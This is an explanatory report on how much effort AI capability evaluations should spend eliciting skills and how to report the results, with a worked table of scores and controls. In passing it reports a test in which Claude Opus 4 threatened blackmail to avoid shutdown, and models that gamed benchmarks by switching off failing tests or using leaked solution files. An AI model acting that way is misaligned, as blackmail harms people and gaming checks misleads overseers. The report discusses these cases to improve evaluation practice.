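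The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the United States, the standards agency NIST has published draft guidance on automated testing, which was open to public comment until the end of March 2026, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

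Developers had already begun to report some of this work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's requirements with eight companies' reports on their models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 results in some tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

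In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that a model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. The people whose abilities matter include those with an undergraduate science degree for known chemical and biological weapons, and a programme with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates for new ones. An elicitation budget that is ample for the first group could be far too small for the second. But Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that people may differ widely on what counts as a good assessment.

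### The case against trying harder

Thorough elicitation is expensive. Three million trials cost $30,000 at one cent each, or $30 million if each trial is a long agent task that costs $10. Independent evaluators often have small budgets, and the International Network says it is an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

The effort can also exceed what any real user would attempt. In the news publishers' case against OpenAI, their experts used more than 250 million prompts. The results may help to show what the models contain, but they are a poor guide to what a reader of the *Times* could get from ChatGPT.

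A result that took great effort to produce can mislead people who don't hear about the effort. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a user's affair unless the user cancelled plans to shut it down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that most news coverage failed to emphasise that the researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail. The test showed that the model could do this in a situation built for the purpose, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

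A high score may not reflect ability, because models sometimes find the answers online, switch off a test that their program fails, or use a solution file left in the test environment. Reading transcripts can reveal this, and NIST recommends sharing them. When people discovered a loophole in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, its public logs let outsiders check how much the loophole had affected the rankings.

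These are good reasons to limit the elicitation effort to what the claim needs and to report that effort beside the score, but they don't make a single-prompt score better evidence of what a model can't do.

### A worked report

Suppose evaluators want to know how well a chat model repairs faulty programs. They write 400 short tasks after the model's training has ended, so it can't have memorised the solutions. They use 4 tasks to explore, 100 as fine-tuning examples and 96 to compare methods, and keep 200 for the final score. Fine-tuning does best on the 96 comparison tasks, so they name it their strongest method before they use the final 200. They also write 60 long tasks, which they use only with the fine-tuned model.

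| Method | Budget | Tasks solved | 95% interval | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, one attempt | 200 runs | 62 of 200 (31%) | 25–38% | Programs written for other tasks: 0 of 200 pass |
| Best of 40 prompts, one attempt | 3,840 runs to choose it, then 200 | 78 of 200 (39%) | 33–46% | Programs written for other tasks: 0 of 200 pass |
| The same best prompt, ten attempts | 2,000 runs | 112 of 200 (56%) | 49–63% | Ten programs written for other tasks: at least one passes in 2 of 200 cases |
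| Fine-tuning, then the simple prompt, one attempt | 100 examples, three days' work, 200 runs | 124 of 200 (62%) | 55–68% | A much weaker model with the same training rises from 4% to 7% |
| The fine-tuned model on long tasks, one attempt | 60 runs | 0 of 60 | up to 5% | Human programmers solve 51 of 60 |

The best prompt had solved 45 of the 96 comparison tasks, or 47%. Its 39% on new tasks is the fairer figure.

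The elicitation gap is 62% minus 31%, or 31 percentage points. The evaluators estimate its uncertainty by comparing the two methods task by task. The model solved 74 tasks only after fine-tuning and 12 only with the simple prompt, which gives a 95% interval of about 23 to 39 points.

Each control checks for a different error. Programs written for other tasks almost never pass, so the checker isn't accepting faulty work. The weaker model gained only 3 points from the same examples, which suggests that they taught little of the skill, though a stronger model might have learned more from them. The zero on long tasks needs a control showing that the tasks can be passed. People can solve most of them, so the evaluators know that the instructions make sense and that the checker can recognise a correct answer.

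For typical use, the evaluators would report 31%, assuming users write prompts like the simple one. A user who can test ten programs and keep one that works should expect about 56%. The evaluators can also report that the fine-tuned model's success rate on long tasks like these is probably below 5%. They can't report that the model is unable to do them, because they tried only one method, once per task.

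Evaluators should publish the model version, the sampling settings, every prompt they tried and the transcripts. They should also name the company that ran the model for them, since the International Network warns that the same model can perform very differently with different providers. As METR recommends, they should say whether they know of any easy way to raise the scores much further, and ask another team to try.
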